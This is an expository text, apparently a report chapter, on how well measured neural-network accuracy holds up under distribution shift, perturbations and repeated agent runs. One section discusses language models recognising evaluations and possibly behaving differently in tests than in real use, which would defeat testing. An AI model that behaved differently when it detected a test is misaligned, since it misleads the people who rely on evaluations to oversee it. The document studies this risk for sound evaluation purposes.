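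More recent work examines when the line should hold. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive conditions under which a change of distribution exposes reliance on shortcuts, and show that the line disappears when those conditions hold. They found that most of the leading datasets still show the line. They therefore consider a good score on most of these datasets weak evidence that a network avoids shortcuts, because relying on shortcuts doesn't hurt accuracy under the shift. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that labelling errors combined with many irrelevant features can also be enough to reverse the relation, so shortcuts are not the only cause.

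Networks that are more accurate on familiar data can also tend to be more accurate on a new dataset as a whole, yet less accurate on most of it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 networks to find abnormalities in chest X-rays from several hospital systems and tested them on 71,433 X-rays from another. Across the networks, accuracy on the familiar systems' X-rays and accuracy on the new ones had a correlation of 0.86. The researchers then searched for the subset of new X-rays with the lowest possible correlation and found one of 55,000 X-rays, 77% of the total, where it was −0.60.

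A search like this might succeed on any data by collecting the images that good networks happened to get wrong, so the researchers evaluated the subsets on networks not used in the search. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and a subset of the most often misclassified images had a correlation near zero. The size of the problem varied widely. In PACS, a set of drawings and photographs, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation contained 250 of 3,929 images.

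The 55,000 patients are harder to characterize. Conditions that the dataset labels "pleural other" are somewhat more common among them, at 68% against 61% in the full set, but this does little to help a radiologist decide which results to double-check. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* quotes one of the researchers, Marzyeh Ghassemi, as warning that the model with the best average performance could be the worst for 6 to 75% of new data. These percentages are the sizes of the subsets found in the different datasets. The words "could be" matter because a negative correlation shows that networks with higher accuracy on familiar data tended to do worse on a subset, not that the top network did worst.

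A further question for language models is whether doing well on one kind of unfamiliar data predicts doing well on another. A plain correlation would mostly reflect better models scoring higher on both. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) therefore removes the part of each score that accuracy on familiar data predicts and correlates what is left. Whether the remaining correlation was positive or negative depended heavily on the language model, so a good result on one kind of unfamiliar data does not reliably predict a good result on another.

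### How far findings about networks travel

There is nevertheless good reason to expect some findings to hold well beyond the cases first studied. Researchers reported in 2013 that tiny, carefully chosen changes to an image can make a network mislabel it. Such changes still fool networks, even though developers have since adopted new designs and begun pretraining on huge collections of data. Pretraining on a lot of general data also still reduces the number of examples a network needs to learn a new task. Biology has older examples. Studies of viruses that infect bacteria led to discoveries about genes that also hold for animals, and work on how *E. coli* switches genes on and off helped explain gene regulation in far more complex organisms.

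In these cases something underlying stayed the same, although people often recognised it only afterwards. The biologists also had the advantage of already knowing a lot about humans, so they could choose what to look for in bacteria. Someone who had studied only *E. coli* might conclude that all organisms reproduce by splitting in two.

The experiments on shifted data suggest that vague findings carry over to new settings more often than precise ones. The finding that accuracy usually falls on new data holds in nearly all of them. Better networks stay better on rebuilt test sets and satellite images, but this pattern fails on Camelyon17. The slope of 1.69 on CIFAR-10 did not carry over to ImageNet, where it was 1.11. A hospital or a car company usually needs a precise finding, such as how often its system will fail where people use it, and the most direct way to learn that is to measure the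 system there.

### A sepsis alarm in a hospital

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, whose patient-record software many American hospitals use, supplied them with a model that repeatedly scored each patient's risk of sepsis. The model was a logistic regression, which is also learned from data but is much simpler than a neural network. Hospitals still had to ask, as they would with a neural network, whether its reported accuracy would hold for their own patients.

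Epic had fitted the model to about 405,000 patient records from three health systems and reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. Like the earlier measure of agents' confidence, the AUC is a share of pairs. Each pair has one patient with sepsis and one without, and the AUC is the share in which the model gives the patient with sepsis the higher score, so guessing gives 0.5.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. It found an AUC of 0.63, with a 95% interval of 0.62 to 0.64.

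| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients who triggered alerts had sepsis. Clinicians were already treating many of the patients it identified. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model identified only 183 who had not received timely antibiotics.

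With nearly 40,000 stays, chance can't explain the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures. But Michigan's patients were different from Epic's original patients, the study covered later years, and the researchers used their own criteria for who had sepsis and when it began. The reported accuracy did not hold at Michigan, but we can't tell from this study how much each difference contributed or what the AUC would be at another hospital.

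In 2022, the news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model and now advised hospitals to train it on their own data before using it. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), a later study from Michigan, examined the effect of timing in about 77,000 adult patients. Using scores from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it about 87% of the time. This fell to 62% using only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% using only scores from before a clinician had ordered a blood culture. Doctors who suspect sepsis order tests and drugs, and the model uses records of those orders, so much of its apparent ability to predict sepsis may have come from the doctors' own suspicions.

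An alarm can also change the facts later used to judge it. If an alert leads a nurse to give antibiotics early and the patient never develops sepsis, the records will show a false alarm. Grote and colleagues call this performativity, meaning that using a model shifts the distribution it must predict. They also distinguish the accuracy of a prediction from the quality of the decision a clinician makes with it. A perfectly accurate alarm would help nobody if tired staff ignored it. Grote and colleagues therefore see randomised trials as the ideal way to learn whether a model improves care, though such trials are harder to run well for software than for drugs. A trial compares patients whose doctors have the alarm with similar patients whose doctors don't, so it measures the combined effect of the alarm and the staff's response.

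### Counting crashes on the road

Reliability is simpler to measure for cars, because people already count crashes and miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than this would take about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

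Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take far more driving, about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so estimating their rate equally precisely would take about 125 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish the safety of these cars before they went on sale.

The argument depends on time as well as statistics, and larger fleets can collect data faster. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work at Waymo, compared crashes over 56.7 million miles driven by the company's driverless taxis, up to the end of January 2025, with those of human drivers. They took Waymo's crashes from reports that American regulators require, and used human crash rates for similar vehicles on similar roads in the same cities.

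| Kind of crash | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death, all crash types | 85% lower | 39–99% |
| Any injury, collisions between vehicles at intersections | 96% lower | 87–99% |
| Airbag deployment, collisions between vehicles at intersections | 91% lower | 76–98% |

The intervals are consistent with Kalra and Paddock's arithmetic. Injuries are common enough for a fairly precise comparison, while the reduction in serious injuries could be anything from modest to nearly total. For deaths, 56.7 million miles is about a fifth of the distance needed, even if no deaths occurred. Waymo later published figures for 127 million miles up to September 2025, which is still less than half the distance needed.

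This evidence comes from real traffic rather than a test set, and a 96% reduction is hard to attribute to luck. The cause is less clear. Human drivers don't report every crash, so researchers have to adjust the human rate upwards for some comparisons, and the result depends on the size of the adjustment. The human average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Waymo's cars are newer than most, carry more sensors and can get help from remote staff, and the company chooses where and when they drive. The comparison therefore covers a whole transport service, of which neural networks are one part. It also doesn't justify the same claim for a city with heavy snow, or for next year's software unless the changes are small.

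### Tests that a model can recognise

The inputs in all these comparisons might be unrepresentative, but nothing in a photograph would lead an image classifier to behave differently during a test. A language model, however, can detect signs of an evaluation in its input, such as an exam-like question or an implausibly tidy office scenario. If it behaves differently when it detects them, its test results may not represent its behaviour in use.

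Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, measured how well 11 freely downloadable models, the largest with 32 billion weights, could tell evaluations from ordinary use. The models classified 400 short texts, half from each source. Their accuracy ranged from 47.5% to 77%, where guessing gives 50%. With 400 texts, chance alone can move a score by about five points in either direction, so several of the models did no better than guessing.

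Manek also looked for the distinction inside the networks by probing, which checks whether a simple weighted sum of a network's internal numbers separates the two kinds of text. The probes had AUCs from 0.59 to 0.87 and generally outperformed the models' own answers. One model with a billion weights had the best probe result, but it classified the texts at about chance level and gave a usable answer for only 60% of them. A probe can show that the information is present in a network without showing that the network uses it.

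Larger models were not consistently better. In Google's Gemma 2 family, the smallest model classified 77% of the texts correctly and the largest 51%. None of the 11 models was among the most capable of its time, so these results are weak evidence about the leading systems. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) tested stronger models on a different collection of transcripts. The best reached an AUC of 0.83, above chance but below the 0.92 that people reached.

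A model may be able to tell a test from real use without behaving differently as a result. To show that recognising a test changes its behaviour, researchers would have to compare how it behaves on matched tasks that differ only in how much they look like tests. Records from real use can show that a model behaves differently there, but not whether this is because it recognises tests or because users ask different questions from testers.

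If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, the usual remedy of running more tests would not work. Srivastava's theorem about hidden conditions covers the extreme case. Suppose a model distinguishes tests from real use perfectly, never fails in tests and always fails in use. The condition for failure then holds for no test inputs and for all inputs in use, so ε is 0 and δ is 1. With a loss of 1 per failure, the guaranteed error is 25 percentage points however many tests anyone runs.

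Testers could still find the model's failures if it sometimes misclassified tests as real use. If it did so for one test in ten, independently each time, and failed those tests, it would have about a 96% chance of failing at least one of 30 tests. Making tests look more like real use, for instance by building them from users' requests, would therefore help more than adding thousands of tests that the model can identify as tests.

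## Experiments that change the input to find what causes failure

When a network does worse at a new hospital, the stains, microscopes and patients may all be different, and the drop in accuracy doesn't show which of them matters. Testers can find out by changing one feature of the input at a time, which is called a perturbation. If they alter only an image's stain colour and the network's label changes, the colour caused the change, because everything else stayed the same.

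### How one change isolates a cause

A network with fixed weights normally gives the same output whenever it receives the same input, so testers can observe it both with and without a change to the input. Language models usually choose words partly at random, but testers can make them always pick the most likely next word, a setting known as greedy decoding. Medical researchers can't observe the same patient both taking and not taking a drug, so they compare groups of similar patients.

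One altered input shows only what happens to that input, so a general statement needs many pairs. Suppose testers take 1,000 spam emails and change "prize" to "pr1ze" in each. The filter catches 60 of them only before the change and 20 only after it. Its accuracy falls by

(60 − 20) / 1,000 = 4 percentage points.

If the new spelling were as likely to help as to hurt, the 80 emails whose result changed would split about evenly. A split as uneven as 60 to 20 would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 times. The drop in accuracy also understates the effect of the spelling, which changed the result for 8% of the emails but lowered accuracy by only 4 points.

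Testers also need a comparison, since any misspelling might confuse the filter. They could change "please" to "p1ease" instead of altering "prize". If accuracy falls just as much, the word "prize" has no special importance.

### Changes too small to see

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change that would make a network mislabel an image. For an image x and a wrong label l, they searched for the smallest r such that

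f(x + r) = l,

where f is the network and r lists the change to each pixel's brightness. They found a barely visible change for every image they tried, on every network they studied. Changes averaging 0.0065 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, were enough to make AlexNet label a range of pictures "ostrich". Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples.

A comparison with random noise shows that the size of the change does not explain the failures. The table gives results for a small network that reads handwritten digits. The network labelled the unchanged versions of all these digits correctly.

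| Change to the digits | Typical change per pixel | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Designed to fool this network | 0.058 | 100% |
| Designed to fool a wider network | 0.065 | 20.3% |
| Random noise | 0.1 | 0% |
| Stronger random noise | 0.3 | 5% |

Random noise nearly twice as strong as the designed change did no harm. Changes designed for one network sometimes fooled others, including networks trained on entirely different examples, so the weakness can't just be an accident of one network's weights.

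*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that networks are vulnerable to small, deliberately chosen changes mainly because they behave too much like simple weighted sums. In a weighted sum, small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in the result. Suppose a network adds up 10,000 brightness values, each with a weight of 1 or −1. Raising every value with weight 1 by 0.01 and lowering every value with weight −1 by 0.01 increases the sum by 100. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and typically change the sum by about 1.

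### Patterns that predict the label but that people can't see

This arithmetic explains how tiny changes can together have a large effect, but not why a network would give weight to such faint details. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that it does so because the details help predict the right label.

They define this precisely for a problem with two classes. Let y be 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and let f(x) measure how strongly some pattern is present in image x, scaled so that its average is zero. The pattern is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robust as well if it stays useful when an adversary makes the worst permitted change δ to each image:

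average of [ min over δ of y·f(x + δ) ] > 0.

A pattern can be useful without being robust. It predicts the label on ordinary images, but someone can make tiny changes to an image so that the pattern indicates the wrong label.

To check whether real images contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set of altered photographs. For example, they changed a photograph of a dog imperceptibly until an ordinary network labelled it "cat", then filed it under "cat". To a person, the images all look mislabelled. They then trained new networks on this set and tested them on normal images with the correct labels.

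| Training set | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on normal images from part of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new label set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The result with random labels doesn't quite rule out the possibility that the alterations might have made the visible parts of each image slightly more like the new class. The test with a fixed relabeling rule does rule this out. If every altered dog image is labeled "cat", a network that learns from what people can see will call normal dogs cats and score close to zero. The network got 43.7% right, compared with the 10% expected from guessing among CIFAR-10's ten classes, so it must have learned from the invisible alterations.

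The same idea helps explain why adversarial examples transfer. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on altered images made with one original network. The designs that learned more from those images were also fooled more often by the original network's adversarial examples.

The experiment does not show that every adversarial example works this way. Ilyas and colleagues mention a researcher who constructed adversarial examples that exploit no useful pattern, and a network can't learn to classify normal images from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one particular set of weights. A tester can't tell which kind a single adversarial example is from the wrong label alone. Ilyas and colleagues could tell the causes apart only because they also changed the training data.

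### Fog, noise and blur

Bad weather affects many more cameras than adversaries do. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) applied 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet test images, including noise, blur, snow, fog and heavy compression. Each was applied at five strengths, giving 75 versions of the test.

Some kinds of damage are harder to cope with than others, so they compared each network with AlexNet, the network from 2012. For each kind of damage, they calculated

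corruption error = 100 × (network's errors over the five strengths) / (AlexNet's errors over the five strengths).

ResNet-50, a design from 2015, averaged 76.7 over the 15 kinds. It scored 57 on changes in brightness and 89 on images that looked as if seen through frosted glass. On undamaged images, its error rate was 23.9% and AlexNet's was 43.5%, so it made about 45% fewer mistakes than AlexNet on those images but only about 23% fewer on damaged ones.

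A network can have a low corruption error simply because it makes fewer mistakes on undamaged images. Suppose damage raises AlexNet's error rate from 40% to 80% and a newer network's from 20% to 60%. The newer network has a corruption error of 75, but both error rates rose by 40 percentage points. When Hendrycks and Dietterich compared these increases, they found almost no improvement between AlexNet and the ResNets.

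These scores are averages over kinds of damage that the researchers chose without any particular network in mind, while Szegedy and colleagues searched for the most harmful change to each image. A delivery company might care mainly about the average, but a bank that reads cheques might care more about the worst case.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also measured how steady a network's labels are. They made short sequences of slightly changing images, such as an image sliding sideways one pixel at a time, and counted how often the label changed from one frame to the next. This count doesn't depend on the right answer, so an inaccurate network can score well.

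### A cat with an elephant's skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues tested the common assumption that image networks recognise objects by their shapes. They first removed texture by turning photographs into black silhouettes or line drawings, and networks did much worse than people on these images. But the networks had been trained on photographs, so unfamiliarity with the altered images could explain the failures just as well.

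They therefore made images in which both cues are present but conflict, such as one with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. They generated 1,280 of these from objects and textures that all four of their networks had recognised separately. People saw each image for 0.3 seconds and chose one of 16 categories. The table counts only answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

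| | Share of answers that matched the shape |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |
| ResNet-50 trained on repainted images | 81% |

For the last row, Geirhos and colleagues repainted the whole ImageNet training set in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which made texture useless for identifying the object. A network of the same design, trained on these images, mostly classified images by shape, so the original network's preference for texture came largely from its training data. Results from a network limited to patches nine pixels wide support this. Local texture was enough for it to do fairly well on the original test, where the right label was among its top five guesses for 70% of images, but that fell to 10% on repainted images.

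The network trained on repainted images was also more robust to almost every kind of distortion except blur. The new training set made shape more useful and also exposed the network to far more varied images, so this comparison can't show whether the improvement came from reliance on shape or from the added variety.

The corruption and texture figures come from networks designed between 2012 and 2015, so they do not measure how the image models of 2026 perform. The repainting experiment shows how much a different training set can change such figures. Newer networks are still vulnerable to adversarial examples, though, and researchers are still working out why.

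### Altered school mathematics

Testers can alter a language model's input more cleanly, because they can swap a word or a number and calculate the new right answer. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then filled in each template in 50 ways.

They also made versions with an extra clause that doesn't affect the answer. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but two of the models subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

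| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | New names and numbers, plus an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Changing only the names made less difference than changing the numbers, and the irrelevant clauses lowered accuracy far more than either. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same question first, all without the irrelevant clause, didn't generally help. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models do not reason logically and instead imitate solution steps from their training data.

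### How much of the drop was real

Two later analyses accept most of the scores but dispute what follows from them. In ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Desi Ivanova and colleagues start with the variation between the 50 sets of questions, which Mirzadeh and colleagues had found surprising. Gemma2-9b-it's scores had a standard deviation of 3.0 points around their average of 79.1%. If each answer were an independent draw with a 79.1% chance of success, the standard deviation would be

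√(0.791 × 0.209 / 100) ≈ 4.1 points.

The scores varied less than this simple model of chance predicts, probably because some templates are easy in every version and others are hard in every version.

Mirzadeh and colleagues rejected this standard, arguing that someone who truly understands a problem should solve every version of it, so any variation in performance across versions counts against the model. They conceded that the results would not be statistically significant under their critics' assumptions. The two sides disagree partly about whether an arithmetic slip is a failure of reasoning. Either kind of error will mislead a person who relies on the answer, but the distinction matters for explaining the failure.

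The templates also changed more than Mirzadeh and colleagues had intended. One original question was about 62 toys, while its template allows only totals between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues measured how well Phi-3.5-mini adds numbers of different sizes. They then estimated that it would get all three sums in the question right 86.6% of the time with numbers near the originals, but 82.1% of the time with the template's larger ones. This 4.5-point gap is close to the model's total drop of 5.9 points. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the same calculation gives a gap of less than one point.

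This estimate concerns a single template, and Mirzadeh and colleagues have evidence that points to the opposite conclusion. They checked the equations in Gemma2-9b-it's answers and found 98.9% correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the altered questions. Over four steps, that difference would lower accuracy by a little more than two percentage points, but accuracy fell by nearly eight.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the experiment on 20 of the open models. They didn't treat the 50 versions of a question as independent tests, and they found a statistically significant change in only eight of the 20 models. The altered questions contained larger numbers overall, and after they allowed for this, the change remained significant in only four of the eight.

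A real effect can fail to reach statistical significance when the sample is small. With only 100 original questions, chance alone can move a score of 87% by more than six points in either direction. The new analysis refutes the claim that nearly all models clearly do worse with new names and numbers, but it doesn't show that the other 12 models are unaffected.

### When the layout matters

Długosz and colleagues also changed how the solutions were written in the eight solved examples that the models saw before each question. The original experiment had used one standard format. The researchers tried four others: slightly different wording, headings such as "Given" and "Solution", and two kinds of computer program.

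In five of the eight affected models, the drop in accuracy caused by new names and numbers was no longer significant with any of the four new layouts. For these models, the finding therefore applied to one particular layout and might not hold for a user who writes the request differently. Meta-Llama-3-8B, however, became much less accurate when the examples were reworded, and often gave no answer. Długosz and colleagues cite earlier studies in which even changing a separator or the capitalization drastically changed what models wrote.

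### What has lasted in newer models

All the models that Długosz and colleagues tested have fewer than 30 billion weights, and none is recent. *TEMPER* (2026) includes stronger models in a test that rewrites problems in more emotional language. The rewording significantly lowered the accuracy of 13 out of 14 open models, both on GSM8K and on a set of science questions. GPT-4o, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 lost only 1 to 3%, which was not statistically significant with 200 to 400 questions.

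Small drops near the top of the scale deserve some attention, because a model that goes from 96% to 94% fails 50% more often. On 300 questions, that is a net loss of six answers, which could easily be chance. But scores fell for all four of these models, so there may be a small real effect, which a larger set of questions could confirm.

The effect of irrelevant clauses is harder to dismiss. Długosz and colleagues didn't analyze the questions that contain them, and a fall from 79% to 22% is too large to attribute to chance or slightly bigger numbers. o1-preview, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering, still lost 15 points. But it dates from 2024, so its score doesn't show whether the reasoning models of 2026 make the same mistake.

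### From a failure to the cue behind it

When changing a feature of the input causes failure, the network doesn't necessarily rely on that feature, though people often conclude that it does. A network may fail on the silhouettes, for example, because it needs texture or because nothing in its training looked like a black shape on a white background.

A network can also rely on a feature even when removing that feature doesn't cause a failure. Suppose a network recognises a cat whenever it detects either the right shape or the right fur. Removing only one of these cues has no effect, because the other is still there. Someone who tested each change separately would wrongly conclude that the network uses neither cue. They would have to remove both at once to see that it uses both.

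The specific wrong answer is often more informative than the fact that the network failed. When a network labels the cat with elephant skin "elephant", mere confusion is an unlikely explanation, since it could have produced any of the other categories. Similarly, the answer of 185 kiwis is off by exactly the five that the extra clause mentioned. Another problem gave today's prices and added that they had been 10% lower last year. The correct bill was $291, but o1-preview answered $261.90, exactly 10% less.

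Even so, these images show only which cue prevails when shape and texture conflict. In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the shape and the fur both indicate a cat, and a network that prefers texture might still use shape to tell a cat from a fox. The percentages also exclude answers that matched neither cue, and many of the images were hard for both people and networks to recognise.

Długosz and colleagues use the pattern of failures across layouts to suggest why individual models fail. The drop in one small model, phi-2, disappeared when it wrote a program to do the calculation, which points to weak arithmetic. In another, gemma-2b, the drop disappeared when the examples listed the quantities under headings, which suggests that it had trouble tracking what each number referred to. These are reasonable guesses, but the researchers acknowledge that the models may have seen some layouts more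 often in training. They recommend looking inside the networks to check.

### Changes that do more than intended

A perturbation isolates a cause only if it changes one thing, and most change more than one. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved their damaged images as lightly compressed files, so an image with added noise also has slight compression damage. A tester can separate the two effects by running the network on images with only the noise, only the compression, both and neither. The altered mathematics problems have the same flaw, because their new numbers are also larger. It is harder to notice there because the experiment was meant to change the numbers, but not to make them larger.

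The accident mattered because two explanations then predicted the same result. New numbers would lower a model's accuracy more than new names if it had memorized the original questions and answers in training, but also if it was bad at adding large numbers. Only a comparison that accounts for the size of the numbers can distinguish the two. In two of the eight affected models, gemma-2-9b and Mathstral, large numbers explained little or nothing, so Długosz and colleagues considered patterns learned from the training data the most likely cause.

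Some changes also alter the right answer. Mirzadeh and colleagues give the example of a phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. In a harder version, the price drops to $0.30 after 25 minutes, and the hour costs $24. A third version adds a 25% discount on bills above $10, which reduces the cost to $18. Gemma2-9b-it's accuracy fell from 79.1% to 68.1% and then 41.8% on questions lengthened in this way, while o1-preview's stayed above 92%. These results show how well the models handle longer problems. They are not evidence of instability, because a model that kept answering $31 would have been wrong.

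It can be unclear whether a clause meant to be irrelevant changes the right answer. One question asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The loaves cost $9 each and the muffins $3, so the intended answer is $60. o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated items and answered $39. A careful reader would probably choose $60, but people don't usually attach an "if" to a question unless it matters, so this is a weaker example of failure than the kiwi question.

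The more an image is changed, the harder it is to tell whether a wrong answer is the network's fault. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to some handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, and a network still got 51% right. Each answer was scored against the digit's label from before the noise was added. Past some point, wrong answers are due more to missing information than to any fault in the network.

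### The changes nobody tried

Each experiment tests one kind of change, and good results on one kind don't guarantee good results on another. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) describes earlier work proving that a network can withstand random noise and still be vulnerable to adversarial examples. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite a study in which training on one type of blur did not protect networks against other types. But robustness sometimes carries over. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that one defence against adversarial examples, which attackers had learned to get around, also made networks steadier under ordinary disturbances.

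No list of changes can be complete. Fifteen kinds of damage can be paired in 105 ways, and five strengths of each kind bring the total to 2,625 combinations, not counting combinations of three or more or kinds of damage that aren't on the list. Searching for the worst change is more efficient than working through a list, but an unsuccessful search may only mean that the search method was weak. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that new attacks often quickly defeated new defences.

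A well-controlled experiment of this kind therefore shows that changing the input caused the output to change, for the inputs and changes that the testers tried. It doesn't show how the network produces that effect. One model might subtract the five small kiwis because "smaller" usually signals subtraction in school problems, and another because it uses every number in the question. Both would answer 185. A tester could distinguish them by making the five kiwis bigger than average, since only the second model should still subtract them. That would show which rule fits the answers better, but not which parts of the network carry it out.

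## Repeated runs, task length and task demands as predictors of success

People who use a network often only want to know whether it will succeed at the next task. Patterns in past results can help them predict this, even if nobody can explain those patterns. Researchers have tried to predict success from repeated attempts at the same task, from how long a task takes a person, and from ratings of the knowledge and skills it requires.

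### Two ways to succeed 70% of the time

Suppose an agent succeeds in 70% of its runs on a set of tasks. It may have a 70% chance of success on every task, or it may always succeed on 70% of the tasks and always fail on the rest. Telling these possibilities apart requires running each task at least twice. With two runs per task, both would succeed on about 49% of the tasks in the first case (0.7 × 0.7) and on 70% in the second.

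Most agents fall somewhere in between. Let p be the agent's chance of success on a particular task. If runs of the same task are independent, the share of tasks on which two runs both succeed is the average of p², and by the definition of variance

average of p² = (average of p)² + variance of p.

Testers can therefore measure how much an agent's chance of success varies between tasks. The variance is the rate at which the agent succeeds twice on the same task minus the square of its average success rate. It is zero for an agent with the same chance on every task and 0.21 (0.70 − 0.49) for the all-or-nothing agent.

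Which agent is better depends on whether the user can check the results. In five attempts at a task, the agent with the same 70% chance on every task succeeds at least once 99.8% of the time, but succeeds all five times only 17% of the time. For the all-or-nothing agent, both figures are 70%. A programmer with good automatic tests would prefer the first agent, because it can keep trying until the tests pass. An airline that lets an agent issue refunds unsupervised might prefer the all-or-nothing agent, as long as staff can find out which requests it can't handle and handle those themselves.

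### Five runs for each of 15 models

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* reports tests of 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted every task in two benchmarks five times. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, where an agent can change bookings and issue refunds. The researchers used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because another team had found errors in the other 24.

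The researchers used greedy decoding where a model allowed it, but the results still varied from run to run. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order can depend on how busy the server is. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks. If that leads an agent to open a different web page, the rest of its run may be completely different.

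To measure consistency, the researchers take the share p̂ of the five runs that succeeded on each task and calculate

consistency = average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)².

A task contributes 1 to the consistency score if all five runs agree, 0.36 if four agree and 0.04 if three agree. An agent that fails every time scores as high as one that succeeds every time, so the score means little without the agent's accuracy. An earlier preprint had a mistake in the calculation.

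With only five runs, chance tends to raise the score. An agent with a 70% chance of success on every task would score 0.16 over infinitely many runs, but about 0.33 on average over five. Even an agent with a 50% chance of success would average 0.2 over five runs.

All 15 models were only modestly consistent, and the newest ones were not reliably better on both benchmarks. Models that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. They tended to take the same kinds of action each time, but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

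The researchers also had a language model reword each task's instructions in five ways, and in separate runs they made tools and connections fail with a probability of 20%. They divided the accuracy under each disturbance by the normal accuracy and capped the result at 1. Most models lost little accuracy when tools failed, but many lost accuracy when the instructions were reworded, by widely varying amounts. This seems surprising, since rewording instructions doesn't obstruct a task the way a broken tool does. One possible reason is that an error message alerts the agent to a failed tool, but the agent gets no such warning when it misreads an instruction.

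They averaged the scores for consistency, robustness and the quality of the agent's stated confidence into an overall reliability score. Over 24 months of releases, this score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy improved much more.

The size of the gap depends partly on how the score is calculated. Most models were already near the maximum for coping with faults, so that part of the average had little room to rise. Consistency had more room, so its slow progress is more informative. But consistency must eventually rise if accuracy keeps rising, because an agent with average accuracy a has a consistency of at least (2a − 1)², which is 0.81 at 95% accuracy. The finding that agents become more accurate without becoming much more consistent therefore applies to agents that still fail fairly often.

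With 26 τ-bench tasks, each one makes up almost 4% of the result. The researchers also acknowledge that they used only two benchmarks and ran each with a single agent program. They add that greedy decoding may make agents look more reliable than they are with the settings that give the best accuracy.

### One network in two set-ups

The choice of harness, the software that passes information between a model and its task, can matter more than the choice of model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, gives scores for the same model in two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that tests whether a model can work out the rules for itself. In the standard harness, which let Astra carry forward notes it chose to keep, the model scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,000. In the other, which kept the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed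 long conversations, it scored 99.9% for $19,000.

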